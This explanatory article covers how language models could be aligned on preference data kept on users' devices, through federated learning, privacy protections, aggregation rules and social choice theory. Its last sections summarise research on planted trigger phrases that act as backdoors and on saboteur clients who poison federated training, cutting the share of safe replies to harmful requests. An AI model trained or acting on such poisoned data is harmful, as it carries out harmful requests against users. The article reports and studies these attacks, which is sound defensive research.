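# Who decides and who answers when AI models are aligned on data held on users' own devices

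## What does it mean to align a model on data that stays on people's devices?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend and act on acceptable values. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, much of this work comes after the model has learned to predict text from a very large amount of writing. Developers record people's judgements of how the model should respond (ratings, comparisons of two responses, corrections), then adjust the model to fit them. These recorded judgements are called alignment data.

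Developers normally gather alignment data from paid raters and users' feedback and keep it on their own servers. They can instead leave the data on people's phones and computers and run the training there. The best-known method is federated learning, which Google researchers introduced in 2016. Private messages, drafts and corrections may show what people want from an assistant better than a paid rating task does, and few people would hand them over. But training this way involves millions of devices and possibly several organisations, where one company used to run the process alone. This makes it harder to say who chose the model's values and who should answer for it when it does harm.

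### How human judgements train a model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method in three steps. First, the developer trains a language model to follow instructions. People then compare the model's responses, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model.

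The middle step turns opinions into numbers. A rater reads one prompt and two responses, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model assigns each response a score r, and a standard formula from the statistics of ranking, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the scores to the choice:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two responses have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters will choose each one half the time. If A scores one point higher, the predicted share choosing A is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then score responses that no human has read, so a limited number of comparisons can guide a very long training run. The language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring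 ones more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because without it the language model tends to produce strange responses that the reward model overrates.

Direct preference optimisation does without the separate reward model. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and trains on the pairs themselves, using this loss (the quantity that training tries to make small):

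loss = −log σ( β·log[π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)] − β·log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] )

Here π is the probability the model in training gives a response, π₀ is the probability under the frozen copy, σ is the S-shaped function from the first formula, and β sets how far the model may drift from that copy. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one than it was at the start. *OpenFedLLM* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this method for training across separate machines because a two-stage process is cumbersome there and restarting an unstable run takes a lot of resources.

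Preference comparisons are only one influence on a modern model. Lambert lists preference training alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and says it mostly teaches a model style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

### One round of federated learning

Suppose an organisation wants to improve an assistant with comparisons stored on users' phones. The organisation that runs the training is the coordinator, and each participant is a client. A round of training goes as follows.

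1. The coordinator sends the current model to a selection of available phones. In Google's system that means phones that are on WiFi, plugged in and sufficiently charged.
2. Each phone trains its copy for a few steps on its own comparisons.
3. Each phone sends back the change in the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour. The comparisons stay where they are.
4. The coordinator combines the changes into one new model and begins the next round.

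The server usually averages the clients' updates, weighting each by the amount of data used to produce it. A phone with 300 comparisons therefore counts three times as much as a phone with 100, so choosing this formula is already a decision about whose judgement prevails. Clients can also be institutions, such as hospitals, which have used the same procedure to train models on medical records they could not pool.

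Keeping the raw data on people's devices protects them only partly. The European Union (2025), in a briefing on federated learning for data protection specialists, warns that an attacker who studies the updates may be able to tell whether a particular record was in the training data, and sometimes to reconstruct part of it. Engineers therefore add further protections.

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the coordinator. Suppose Ana's phone has to report 4 and Ben's has to report 7. The two phones agree on a random number, 53, which Ana's phone adds to its number and Ben's subtracts. The coordinator receives 57 and −46, which add up to the correct total of 11, but it can't work out either phone's original number from them. Real protocols do this for every number in an update, across large groups of phones, and can recover when some drop out. According to *Federated Learning in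 Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), the guarantee for the single-server version holds against an "honest-but-curious" server, one whose operator follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages. Secure aggregation also prevents the coordinator from inspecting an individual update that seems suspicious.

Differential privacy limits what the finished model can reveal. If the model were trained twice, once with Ana's data and once without, no outcome would be more than e^ε times as probable in one case as in the other, apart from a tiny allowance δ. To achieve this, the coordinator caps the size of each phone's contribution and adds random noise to the total. A smaller ε means more privacy. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, call ε = 1 a strong guarantee and ε = 10 a reasonable one. But e¹ is about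 2.7 and e¹⁰ is about 22,000, so the "reasonable" guarantee, taken literally, is very weak. It describes the worst case, though, and Xu and Zhang point to audits suggesting that trained models leak less than the worst case allows.

A model that hardly depends on any one person's data cannot expose her secrets, but it also cannot reflect her views unless enough other people share them. Keyboard engineers have little reason to worry about this side effect, but it matters for alignment.

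### What "user-owned" means in law

In most legal systems, a phone's user owns the device but has a set of rights over the data on it rather than ownership, although people often describe the data as belonging to the user. European data protection law, for instance, lets people see and correct personal data about them, withdraw consent they have given and, in many situations, demand deletion. Ownership would be awkward to assign even for a single comparison record, because the user wrote the prompt and made the choice, but the company's model wrote both responses.

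The law still applies to training when the data stays on the device. According to the European Union's briefing, local processing of personal data needs a valid legal basis, transparency and security. The briefing also notes that updates and finished models are not necessarily anonymous, and that whether they count as personal data depends on the case. It says federated learning keeps data under control, meaning under the control of the "controller", the legal term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data. In a consumer product, that will often be the company rather than the person holding the phone.

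Several other parties stand between that person and the finished model:

- the device maker, which controls what software may run in the background;
- the coordinator, which runs the rounds and normally holds the resulting model;
- the model developer, which picks the starting model and the training method;
- the deployer, which puts the model into a product or service;
- possibly an intermediary, such as a data cooperative or data trust, which deals with the coordinator on users' behalf.

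Daly and colleagues proposed in 2024 that users could delegate their choices about training to an organisation they trust. But in the large consumer systems, one company fills nearly every role. Google develops Android, coordinates the training of its keyboard models and deploys them. Apple fills the same roles for its own systems and also makes the phones.

### What Google and Apple have deployed

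Google's Gboard, a keyboard app for phones, is the best-documented case. Its small language models predict the next word, correct errors and suggest completions. Xu and Zhang reported that by February 2024 Google had launched more than 30 such models in over 15 countries, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 and δ fixed at 10⁻¹⁰. A typical round used about 6,500 phones. For the Brazilian Portuguese model, which had the strongest guarantee, Google used more than 12,000 phones per round and let each one take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds. Secure aggregation covered only some models, including those for US English and Spanish in Spain. For the others, users had to trust Google to combine the updates without looking at them.

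Adapting small models to users' typing brings modest gains. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports improvements of 3% to 13% on key production metrics. It also reports a 22.8% relative gain in next-word accuracy, but that gain came from pre-training on artificial text instead of ordinary web text and did not depend on private data. By then, every Gboard production model that learned from user data used federated learning with differential privacy.

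In 2026 Google changed the design so that training data no longer stays on the device. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system now in production in which phones encrypt their raw training examples and upload them. Servers decrypt the examples only inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of hardware meant to keep out even the server's operator. Before uploading, the phone checks a public log that lists every program allowed to use its data. Outsiders can read the same log and confirm that the programs add the promised noise.

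The new system trained an English model in three weeks instead of two months, with a privacy budget one third the size. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each arm, typing speed and the rate at which users modified suggestions held steady. The new system also drew on phones more evenly. In one run of the old system, on a Japanese model, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed, and phones were more likely to be included if they were available often or when few others were. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them evenly. Uneven participation probably does little harm to autocorrect, but it would matter more in a model of people's values, which would reflect only the people whose phones were charging at the right moment.

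Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current sealed hardware has known security limitations. Their design also lets developers load private, proprietary processing steps at run time. Auditors can check that these steps leave the privacy guarantee intact, but they cannot necessarily see what the steps do with the text. Outsiders can therefore verify privacy, but they learn much less about how the model will behave.

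Apple has built its own federated learning system, which led to models for Siri's speech recognition and the QuickType keyboard, according to Daly and colleagues. For Apple Intelligence, its newer set of generative features, Apple has described a different method, in which the phone answers questions but doesn't train a model. To find popular requests for Genmoji, its custom emoji, Apple asks the phones of users who have opted in to share device analytics whether they have seen a certain phrase, and the phones sometimes reply at random. In a simplified version, each phone gives the true answer half the time and otherwise flips a coin. If 10% of phones have seen the phrase, 30% will reply "yes", and Apple can calculate the 10% from this because it knows how often phones flip the coin. It can't be sure that any particular phone that replied "yes" has seen the phrase, since the reply may have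 been random. Apple sets the amount of randomness so that it can detect a phrase only when hundreds of people use it.

For email summaries, Apple uses a language model to write many artificial emails. It converts each to an embedding, a list of numbers that captures topic, language and length, and sends the embeddings to participating phones. Each phone compares them with a few recent real emails and returns a noisy signal indicating which artificial email is closest. Apple learns which artificial emails are most typical overall and uses them to generate data for training and testing. The real emails never leave the phone. When Apple described this method, it said that it did not train its foundation models on users' private data. But Miller (2026) reported in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* that since September 2026 users can opt in to sharing data for that purpose.

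All of this concerns typing, speech recognition, emoji and summaries. Neither company describes using phones to teach a model what to refuse, how frank to be or whose interests to put first. One of them might be doing so without announcing it, but the public evidence on training a model's values this way comes from research.

### Federated value alignment as research

The obvious obstacle is size, because the language models behind chatbots have billions of parameters. In 2024 Daly and colleagues wrote that federated systems could reliably train only models with millions of parameters, and Google's 2026 system has so far trained models with up to 10 million.

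OpenFedLLM, the 2024 project by Ye and colleagues, was an early attempt to bridge that gap, and it named the idea "federated value alignment". The project cited an estimate that good public text would run out before 2026, and proposed private data as the next source. Progress has continued past that date, partly because developers now generate so much training data artificially. The case for private alignment data therefore rests more on its quality and on whose views it contains.

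The method froze a model of 6.7 billion parameters and trained a small add-on of about 4.2 million, so clients exchanged only 0.06% of the total. Each client still has to hold and run the frozen model, and the value alignment experiments ran on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip. The experiments simulated five clients, with two active in each round, and used public datasets in place of private ones.

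In an experiment using a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, the starting model refused 15.6% of a set of harmful requests. Training on one client's share of the data raised this to 31.4%, and plain federated averaging across the clients raised it to 39.0%. One alternative formula for combining the clients' updates reached 44.8% and another only 19.2%, worse than training alone, so the choice of formula mattered more than the choice to federate. The comparison also favours federated training, because a client training alone has only a fraction of the data and the experiment did not include a model trained on all the data in one place, which a company would otherwise build.

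A more serious limitation for anyone interested in values is that all five clients held much the same mixture of opinions, because the researchers split each preference dataset at random. Ye and colleagues recognised conflicting cultural and ethical values as an open problem and suggested grouping like-minded clients. The problem was still open two years later. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) observes that existing federated methods produce a single model fitted to an aggregate preference, and tests whether one or several shared models make a better starting point for personal reward models. An average of the clients' models was a strong starting point. This is encouraging for personalisation, but it doesn't settle what the shared model should do when its contributors want opposite things.

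### Control over the data and control over the model

Even if the engineering problems were solved, people whose judgements trained a model might have no say in it. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) argues that nothing in federated learning ensures they would. The paper separates three layers at which a community can exercise control. Storage concerns where the data sits and who can reach it. Circulation covers the terms on which the data moves, including licensing, payment and the right to withdraw. Learning covers who may train a model, on what conditions, and who then holds, changes and deploys the result.

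Perry and colleagues take their cases from the arts. Fifteen British choirs recorded a dataset for the Choral Data Trust, a project of the Serpentine gallery in London, and consented to training on it. The choirs do not decide who may adapt the resulting model or what happens to it after the exhibition. Members of the TRANSFER Data Trust, a cooperative of artists, can remove their work from its archive, but they have no equivalent way to remove it from a model. The researchers conclude that creators have gained control over how their work is stored and circulated, but that at the learning layer they have so far gained only the ability to consent.

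The same structure applies to alignment data as to choral recordings, although a singer has a claim to her voice that a person who prefers response A to response B may not have to her click. The version of Google's definition of federated learning that Daly and colleagues proposed in 2024 asks that clients keep full control over their data, over which programs may use it and over how those programs anonymise it, but it does not include control over the finished model. A Gboard user can opt out of training, but she has no vote on what the model becomes, and differential privacy guarantees that her opting out will make almost no difference to it.

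## At which steps are a model's values chosen, and by whom?

At least nine decisions, made at different times, shape a model's values, so giving that Gboard user a vote would decide less than it might seem to. The decisions come roughly in this order.

1. The developer picks the base model, which already favours some answers before anyone has rated anything.
2. Someone picks the prompts and the responses that people compare. Even a phone user who writes her own prompts can't choose anything that neither of the model's two responses contains.
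3. Someone decides who takes part. In federated training the coordinator sets the conditions a phone must meet, and the user can usually refuse. In ordinary training the company hires raters. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, reported that OpenAI had restricted its raters to people who agreed with its researchers' judgements, and that about half were Filipino or Bangladeshi.
4. The developer decides which signal counts as approval. It might be a comparison, a thumbs-up or a suggestion that the user leaves unedited. People may reward flattery with a click and still say, if asked, that they don't want it.
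5. If the system treats users as groups, the coordinator draws the groups, for instance by country or by similarity of taste.
6. The coordinator picks the aggregation rule, the formula that combines many people's ratings into one.
7. The developer limits how far training may move the model from its base.
8. The developer, or a deployer that trains the model further, adds safety training, which can override what users' ratings taught the model.
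9. The developer decides whether each user gets a personal version, and how far it may differ from everyone else's.

In the systems described so far, users supply the judgements and decide whether to take part, and the company decides nearly everything else. Some companies have consulted the public on how models should behave, but the companies choose what to do with the answers. Research systems are no more democratic, since the researchers in the federated experiments below chose the base model, the clients and the rule.

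A developer can make some of these decisions without noticing. For example, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on pooled labels from unrepresentative contractors follows an implicit rule for combining those labels rather than society's preferences.

### One set of ratings, three different models

Suppose N groups of users rate responses from 0 to 1. Group g holds an amount of data n_g and gives response y the rating r_g(y). Training raises a combined reward R(y), which the coordinator can calculate in several ways.

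Averaging by amount of data: R(y) = Σ n_g·r_g(y) / Σ n_g

Equal averaging over groups: R(y) = (1/N) · Σ r_g(y)

Worst-off group: R(y) = the lowest r_g(y) of any group

Ordinary federated averaging resembles the first formula, although it averages model updates rather than ratings.

Now let groups A, B and C own 60%, 30% and 10% of the devices, with the same amount of data on each device.

| Response | Group A (60%) | Group B (30%) | Group C (10%) | Average by device | Equal group average | Worst-off group |
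|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | **0.73** | 0.533 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.59 | **0.567** | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | **0.55** |

Averaging by device selects X, which the largest group loves and the smallest strongly dislikes. Averaging the groups equally selects Y. The worst-off rule selects Z, which only group C likes best. The same ratings would therefore train three different models, depending on the rule.

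Averaging by device counts every person equally, but the same majority can win every time. Equal averaging prevents that by giving a member of C six times the weight of a member of A. The worst-off rule protects people from responses they find intolerable, but sometimes other users lose much more in total than those people gain. In moving from Y to Z, for example, 90% of users lose 0.05 each so that the other 10% can gain 0.05 each.

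There are also rules in between. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, proposed a family of them with one adjustable number, α:

R(y) = (1/α) · log[ (1/N) · Σ e^(α·r_g(y)) ]

At α = 0 the formula becomes the equal average. Its result approaches the lowest group rating as α falls towards minus infinity, and the highest as α rises towards plus infinity. In the example, X wins when α is above about 0.64, Y wins between −13.9 and 0.64, and Z wins below −13.9. Park and colleagues show that rules in this family satisfy six axioms from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. The axioms therefore don't determine which α to use.

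Whoever defines the groups can change the result without changing the rule. If the coordinator splits A into two age groups that rate everything alike, equal averaging now covers four groups, and X beats Y by 0.625 to 0.575. If it instead merges B and C, the merged group rates X 0.475, Y 0.575 and Z 0.55. The worst-off rule can protect only groups that someone has defined, so it no longer considers B and C separately, and its choice switches from Z to Y.

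The base model can matter more than any of this, because training penalises moving too far from it. If β is the strength of that penalty and R(y) is the reward for response y, a fully trained model in theory gives each response its original probability multiplied by e^(R(y)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Equal averaging gives Y a reward 0.033 higher than X, so if β is 0.05, training roughly doubles the odds of Y against X. If the base model was ten times as likely to produce X as Y, the finished model is still about five times as likely to produce X, and users will mostly get X even though their averaged rewards favour Y.

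### What experiments on aggregation have found

The first federated systems for preference training were designed to produce a consensus. In *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), each client trains a selector, a small model that picks the better of two responses. In the simpler version, FedBis, the server merges these selectors into one. It then generates pairs of responses to its own prompts, uses the merged selector to label the better response in each pair, and trains the language model on the results. The clients' preferences therefore affect the model only through prompts the server chose.

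FedBiscuit, the more elaborate version, deals with disagreement by sorting clients into three or five clusters, each with its own selector. The selectors then decide by majority vote. Wu and colleagues keep the clusters equal in size: when too many clients fit one cluster best, the server moves the surplus to clusters that fit them less well. With three clusters, each holds a third of the clients, so a like-minded 10% of users has to share a cluster with others. Even a minority large enough to fill a cluster is outvoted two to one whenever the other two selectors disagree with it.

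Wu and colleagues tested summarisation with 53 clients, each built from one human rater's data, and question answering with 200 simulated clients built from Reddit data, using likes as a measure of approval. An AI judge compared the summaries with human-written ones. Google's Gemma-2B model won 67.3% of these comparisons before preference training, 86.7% after training with FedBis, and 78.5% after training with FedBiscuit using three clusters of clients. With a different selector model, FedBiscuit did better than FedBis, winning 83.8% against 77.3%. The researchers note that the summary raters had met regularly to reach agreement, so there was little disagreement for clustering to address.

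In question answering, Gemma-2B's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 2.4% to at most 4.6%. Replacing the server's Reddit prompts with prompts from a safety dataset raised FedBis's win rate from 3.9% to 4.6%, about as much as any change in how the clients' preferences were combined. All these scores measure writing quality as judged by an AI, and they don't show whether the final model reflects any client's values.

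Later work deals with groups more directly. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *PluralLLM*, trained a model to predict how a group would answer a survey question, given a few of its other answers. Each client was a group from the Pew Research Center's international surveys, weighted by how much data it had. Federated training scored about 4% higher than centralised training on groups left out of training, and its scores were about as even across those groups.

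Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) then used this predictor in place of the groups themselves in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, where each country is a client. A language model answers multiple-choice questions from the same surveys, each country's predictor scores how close the answer is to that country's opinion, and the server combines the scores. The researchers compared taking the minimum, maximum or equal average of the scores with an adaptive rule that favours groups the model has served badly so far.

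Srewa and colleagues report that the adaptive rule was consistently fairer, but the differences are often tiny. In one set of runs, the average distance between the model's answers and the countries' opinions was 0.05 under three of the rules and 0.03 under the maximum. When the model had to rank the answers, the adaptive rule had the best average score, 0.61 against 0.58 for equal averaging. Equal averaging did slightly better for the worst-served country, 0.47 against 0.45. They acknowledge that these surveys may be unusually well suited to agreement between groups. The choice of rule can't make much difference where countries mostly want similar things.

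The follow-up, by Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, refined the adaptive rule and tested it on three models and two surveys, one international and one American. Each group's weight depends on h_g, a running average of how well the model has matched that group:

weight of group g = e^((1 − h_g)/0.1) / Σ e^((1 − h)/0.1), with the sum over all groups

A group whose running score is 0.2 lower than another's gets about 7.4 times the other group's weight. Once the scores are nearly equal, the system returns to a plain average.

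The worst-served group did up to 28% better under APPA than under equal averaging. The 28% figure comes from Gemma-2-2B ranking survey answers by country. Before training, the model scored 0.434 for its worst-served country. The researchers first trained it on the most common answer to each question, which lowered that score to 0.329 and the average over all countries from 0.461 to 0.339. (The other two models improved at this step.) Preference training then raised the worst-served country's score to only 0.359 with equal averaging, but to 0.461 with APPA. Most of APPA's gain therefore made up for the loss from training on majority answers. The benefit was smaller elsewhere. On the same ranking task with American demographic groups, Gemma's lowest score was 0.309 under equal averaging and 0.315 under APPA.

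These numbers are weak evidence about real users. The models in the survey experiments have at most 3 billion parameters, and the questions are multiple choice. One asks whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union. A person's answer to that is an opinion about Germany, and she may not want her assistant to repeat it. Treating a country as one client also averages away the minorities inside it before any fairness rule is applied, and gives a Canadian about 35 times the weight of an Indian. Both the training and the scoring rely on predicted preferences, so if the predictor misjudges a small group, the system can score well for that group while fitting a distorted version of its preferences.

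### How privacy protection can drown out a small group

The cap and the noise that hide individuals under differential privacy can make small groups disappear along with them.

Suppose a round has 6,500 phones, about the size of a typical Gboard round, and each phone reports 1 if its owner wants some change in the model's behaviour and 0 otherwise. The coordinator adds noise with a typical size of 100 to the total. If 650 owners want the change, their reports stand out clearly, but 65 reports move the total by less than the noise does. Repeating the round a hundred times would help, because 65 reports per round would add up to 6,500 while the noise, which partly cancels out, would grow only to about 1,000. But each repetition uses up some of the privacy budget, and a small language community soon runs out of fresh phones if each may take part only once or twice.

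The cap probably works in the same direction. Phones whose owners disagree with the current model tend to send larger changes, so the cap trims those changes more.

Rules that protect groups need a separate score for each group, which makes the problem worse. Suppose group C has 20 members and the system publishes its average rating of each response with ε = 1. The noise normally added to such an average is typically about 0.07. In the example above, C preferred Z to Y by only 0.05, so the noise could easily make C appear to prefer Y. For a group of 2,000, the noise would be below 0.001. Under the worst-off rule, a group as small as C can still decide the outcome, so the noise in its scores may determine which response is chosen.

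Minimum counts are cruder. If the threshold is in the hundreds, as in Apple's emoji system, a phrase that 80 people share won't show up, however much they care about it. That hardly matters for emoji, but the same threshold applied to complaints about insulting or dangerous responses would hide any fault that affects only a few dozen people, such as speakers of a rare dialect or patients with an uncommon disease.

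The preference experiments described above used no privacy noise, so the size of the effect in this kind of training is unknown. A coordinator can reduce the effect by collecting more data from small groups or by merging them, though merging blurs their differences. A community might prefer a weaker privacy guarantee if that meant the model would reflect its views, but in Google's and Apple's systems the company sets the guarantee. The noise level and the minimum count are therefore decisions about values, even though engineers usually treat them as privacy settings.

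### Is there a neutral rule?

It would be convenient if mathematics could pick the aggregation rule and spare everyone the argument. The best-known result in social choice theory says that it can't, at least when people supply rankings. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) sets out Arrow's impossibility theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Suppose a rule must

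- work for any set of individual rankings;
- produce a consistent overall ranking;
- put A above B whenever everyone does;
- order A and B only by how people rank those two, whatever they think of other options.

With three or more options, the only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

Mishra, who applied the theorem to preference training, gives an example of the source of the problem. In it, 30% of raters rank three responses 1, 2, 3; 45% rank them 2, 3, 1; and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. A majority of 55% prefers response 1 to response 2, 75% prefer 2 to 3, and 70% prefer 3 to 1, so no response beats both of the others. Response 2 wins if only first choices are counted, but response 1 wins if response 3 is eliminated and a run-off is held.

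*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) notes that the Bradley–Terry method, the standard way to train a reward model, ranks responses as a Borda count would. In a Borda count, a response gets one point each time a voter ranks it above another response. Suppose 60 raters rank three responses J, K, L and 40 rank them K, L, J. J gets 120 points, K gets 140 and L gets 40, so K wins, although 60% of raters prefer J to K. Without L, J would win by 60 to 40. Whoever chooses the responses that raters compare can therefore change the winner by adding a response that has no chance of winning.

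Reward models can even go against a unanimous preference. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the standard method and broad generalisations of it fail basic axioms. In one of their constructions, every voter prefers one response to another, yet the reward model scores the preferred response lower. Simple reward models can't fit every comparison at once, so training fits common comparisons, and those between very different responses, at the expense of rarer ones. Hollender and Kraiczy showed that the failure can persist in more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width.

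They also found that the unanimity guarantee holds again in an idealised setting where the comparisons cover all directions evenly and the gaps between responses are equal in size, although majority preferences can still lose. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that produces fewer violations than the standard method but does not eliminate them. These proofs show that violations are possible but provide little evidence of how often they occur. Large numbers of raters also rarely agree unanimously. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, that a developer wants the model to satisfy together.

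Some rules are still better than others, and it is easy to read too much into Arrow's theorem. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) cautions that preference training differs from an election in ways that affect how the classic theorems apply. One way around Arrow's theorem is to collect ratings instead of rankings, as in the example with groups A, B and C, because averaging ratings meets Arrow's conditions once they are adapted to ratings. But averaging assumes that 0.9 from one person means the same as 0.9 from another, which nobody can check. It also rewards exaggeration, since someone who gives only 0s and 1s has more influence than someone who gives 0.4s and 0.6s. An adaptive rule like APPA's gives groups a further reason to exaggerate, because a group that always seems dissatisfied gains weight. Park and colleagues propose charging raters in a way that makes honesty their best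 policy, which is elegant but hard to imagine on a billion phones.

Mishra's more modest, practical proposal is that developers should publish the voting rule they use, for example in the model card, the document that describes a model at release. He noted in 2023 that companies such as OpenAI did not do so. The proposal is reasonable even if the theorem has little to do with chatbots. If the rule can change the winner, the raters have good reason to want to know what it is.

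### Would a personal version for everyone solve it?

Perhaps nobody needs a common rule if every user can have her own model. This works well for many preferences. For example, one person's wish for short replies doesn't harm another who wants long ones.

But a personal version normally starts from a shared model, which still depends on who trained it. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, simulated 40 clients who preferred either elementary or PhD-level responses, and either humorous or non-humorous ones. When each of the four groups had ten clients, the shared reward model predicted preferences no better than chance, because opposing ones cancelled out. It had still learned to recognise the differences clients cared about, and after ten training steps on each client's own data, accuracy rose to 93.45%.

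With groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5, the shared model favoured the larger groups, and average accuracy after the same ten steps was 61.75%. One of the small groups started near 10%, while one of the large ones started at 98%. Drawing clients evenly from the four groups brought the average after ten steps back to 92.35%, and training the shared model for twice as long brought it to 90.55%. So unequal group sizes mostly slow training down, and a coordinator who knows about the imbalance can largely correct for it. With 34 real people judging summaries, the balanced method did only slightly better than ordinary federated training, at 64.4% against 63.0% after 240 steps.

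Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, went on to train the language model itself. Half of their simulated clients held only comparisons about helpfulness, and half only comparisons about harmlessness. The system describes each client's preferences with a short list of numbers, and the server trains a model that adjusts its responses to those numbers. With 100 clients, Gemma-2B trained this way beat a frozen baseline on helpfulness in 60.2% of cases and on harmlessness in 92.5%, as judged by GPT-4o. FedBiscuit's single consensus model scored 43.4% and 76.1%. Clients in the minority also fared reasonably well. In tests with ten clients and a smaller model, the harmlessness score was 87.2% when a fifth of clients preferred harmlessness and 90.3% when four fifths did.

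The researchers decided in advance that there were two types of preference. The server sorts the clients into two equal clusters, and training pulls each client's profile towards one type or the other. Neither type represents a user who cares most about privacy, or about not being lectured. Both methods also require the server to learn something about each client's preferences, by assigning her to a group or collecting her profile. Secure aggregation is meant to prevent the coordinator from learning this about individuals, but a system may need to identify the members of minorities before it can look after them.

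The choice of types raises a more serious problem, because harmlessness, unlike humour, isn't a matter of taste. If a user wants an assistant that will help him harass a former partner, the model is trained on his preferences, although the former partner has the most at stake. Koo and colleagues acknowledge that extreme personalisation could reinforce harmful biases, and call for robust guardrails. Someone has to write those guardrails and decide which traits users may change, what a new user gets by default, and whether a parent or an employer can set limits for others.

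Leaving private matters to individuals won't settle everything, as another theorem shows. The economist Amartya Sen imagined two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides about his own reading, Lewd reads the book, yet both would prefer that Prude read it. Sen proved that no general rule can always respect preferences that everyone shares and also give even two people the final say over one private matter each.

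Mishra concludes from this that developers should build separate models for particular groups and purposes. But the conflict arises because Prude and Lewd each care about what the other reads, and a second copy of the book wouldn't change that. People also care about what other people's assistants do. They may not want anyone's assistant to write propaganda, flatter a teenager or explain how to make a weapon, and personal settings don't let them control that. At present the developer decides which of these wishes to enforce on everyone.

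## If the model behaves badly, can the cause be traced?

Even when a developer enforces limits on everyone, the model will sometimes break them. For example, an assistant trained on people's phones might start giving dangerous medical advice or refusing questions from one ethnic group. Researchers can sometimes identify a participant who broke a training rule, but so far only in small experiments. They have no comparable way to trace a bad value that thousands of people taught the model by honestly reporting what they liked, and in that case it may be that no contributor is at fault.

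### Privacy hides the evidence

In the earlier example of secure aggregation, Ana's phone reported 4, Ben's reported 7, and the coordinator learned only the total, 11. If the total should have been 8, the coordinator knows that something went wrong but can't tell whose phone caused it. The same problem occurs on a larger scale with thousands of phones.

When the coordinator can see each client's update, tracing can work rather well. Gill, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *ProToken*, start from the fact that federated averaging is linear. If the shared model's parameters θ are a weighted average of the clients' parameters θ_i, then a neuron's output for an input h (before its non-linear step) is the same weighted average of what each client's version would have produced:

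θ·h = Σ ρ_i·(θ_i·h), where ρ_i is client i's share of the data

ProToken computes these separate outputs for a few late layers each time the model generates a word. It gives more weight to the neurons that most affected that word, then adds up each client's scores over the whole response.

In the tests, some clients had trained on a planted phrase that always triggered the same reply. With six clients, two of which had trained on the phrase, ProToken picked one of those two 98.62% of the time on average. With 55 clients, its accuracy stayed above 92%, but 25 of them had trained on the phrase, so a random guess would have been right 45% of the time. A planted phrase also leaves a much clearer trace than an opinion would. The bigger obstacle is that ProToken needs every client's individual model, which secure aggregation is designed to hide.

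Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, look for evidence that is still available under secure aggregation. A hospital in a joint project knows its own update, so it can work out what the combined model would be without that update. If each hospital reported how much worse the model gets without its update, a hospital that wanted a bigger reward would have a reason to exaggerate. The researchers therefore propose that each hospital report how much all the others add as a group. A hospital's score then comes from everyone's reports except its own. With ten hospitals, Hospital 3 is among "the others" in all nine reports that count towards its score, while each of the remaining hospitals is in only eight, so the average leans towards Hospital 3's contribution.

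With thousands of phones, that lean would almost disappear. The method also assumes that nobody sabotages the training, colludes or registers under false names, so it offers little protection against a saboteur. It suits partners who want to share rewards fairly or spot poor data.

### How few harmful participants it takes

A minority of saboteurs can make a model much less safe. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which ten clients trained a model of 7 billion parameters. Three of the ten were saboteurs, which trained on replies that complied with harmful requests. When all the clients were honest, an AI judge rated 66% of the finished model's replies to harmful requests as safe. With the three saboteurs, that share fell to 26%, and with a second set of harmful data it fell to 11%.

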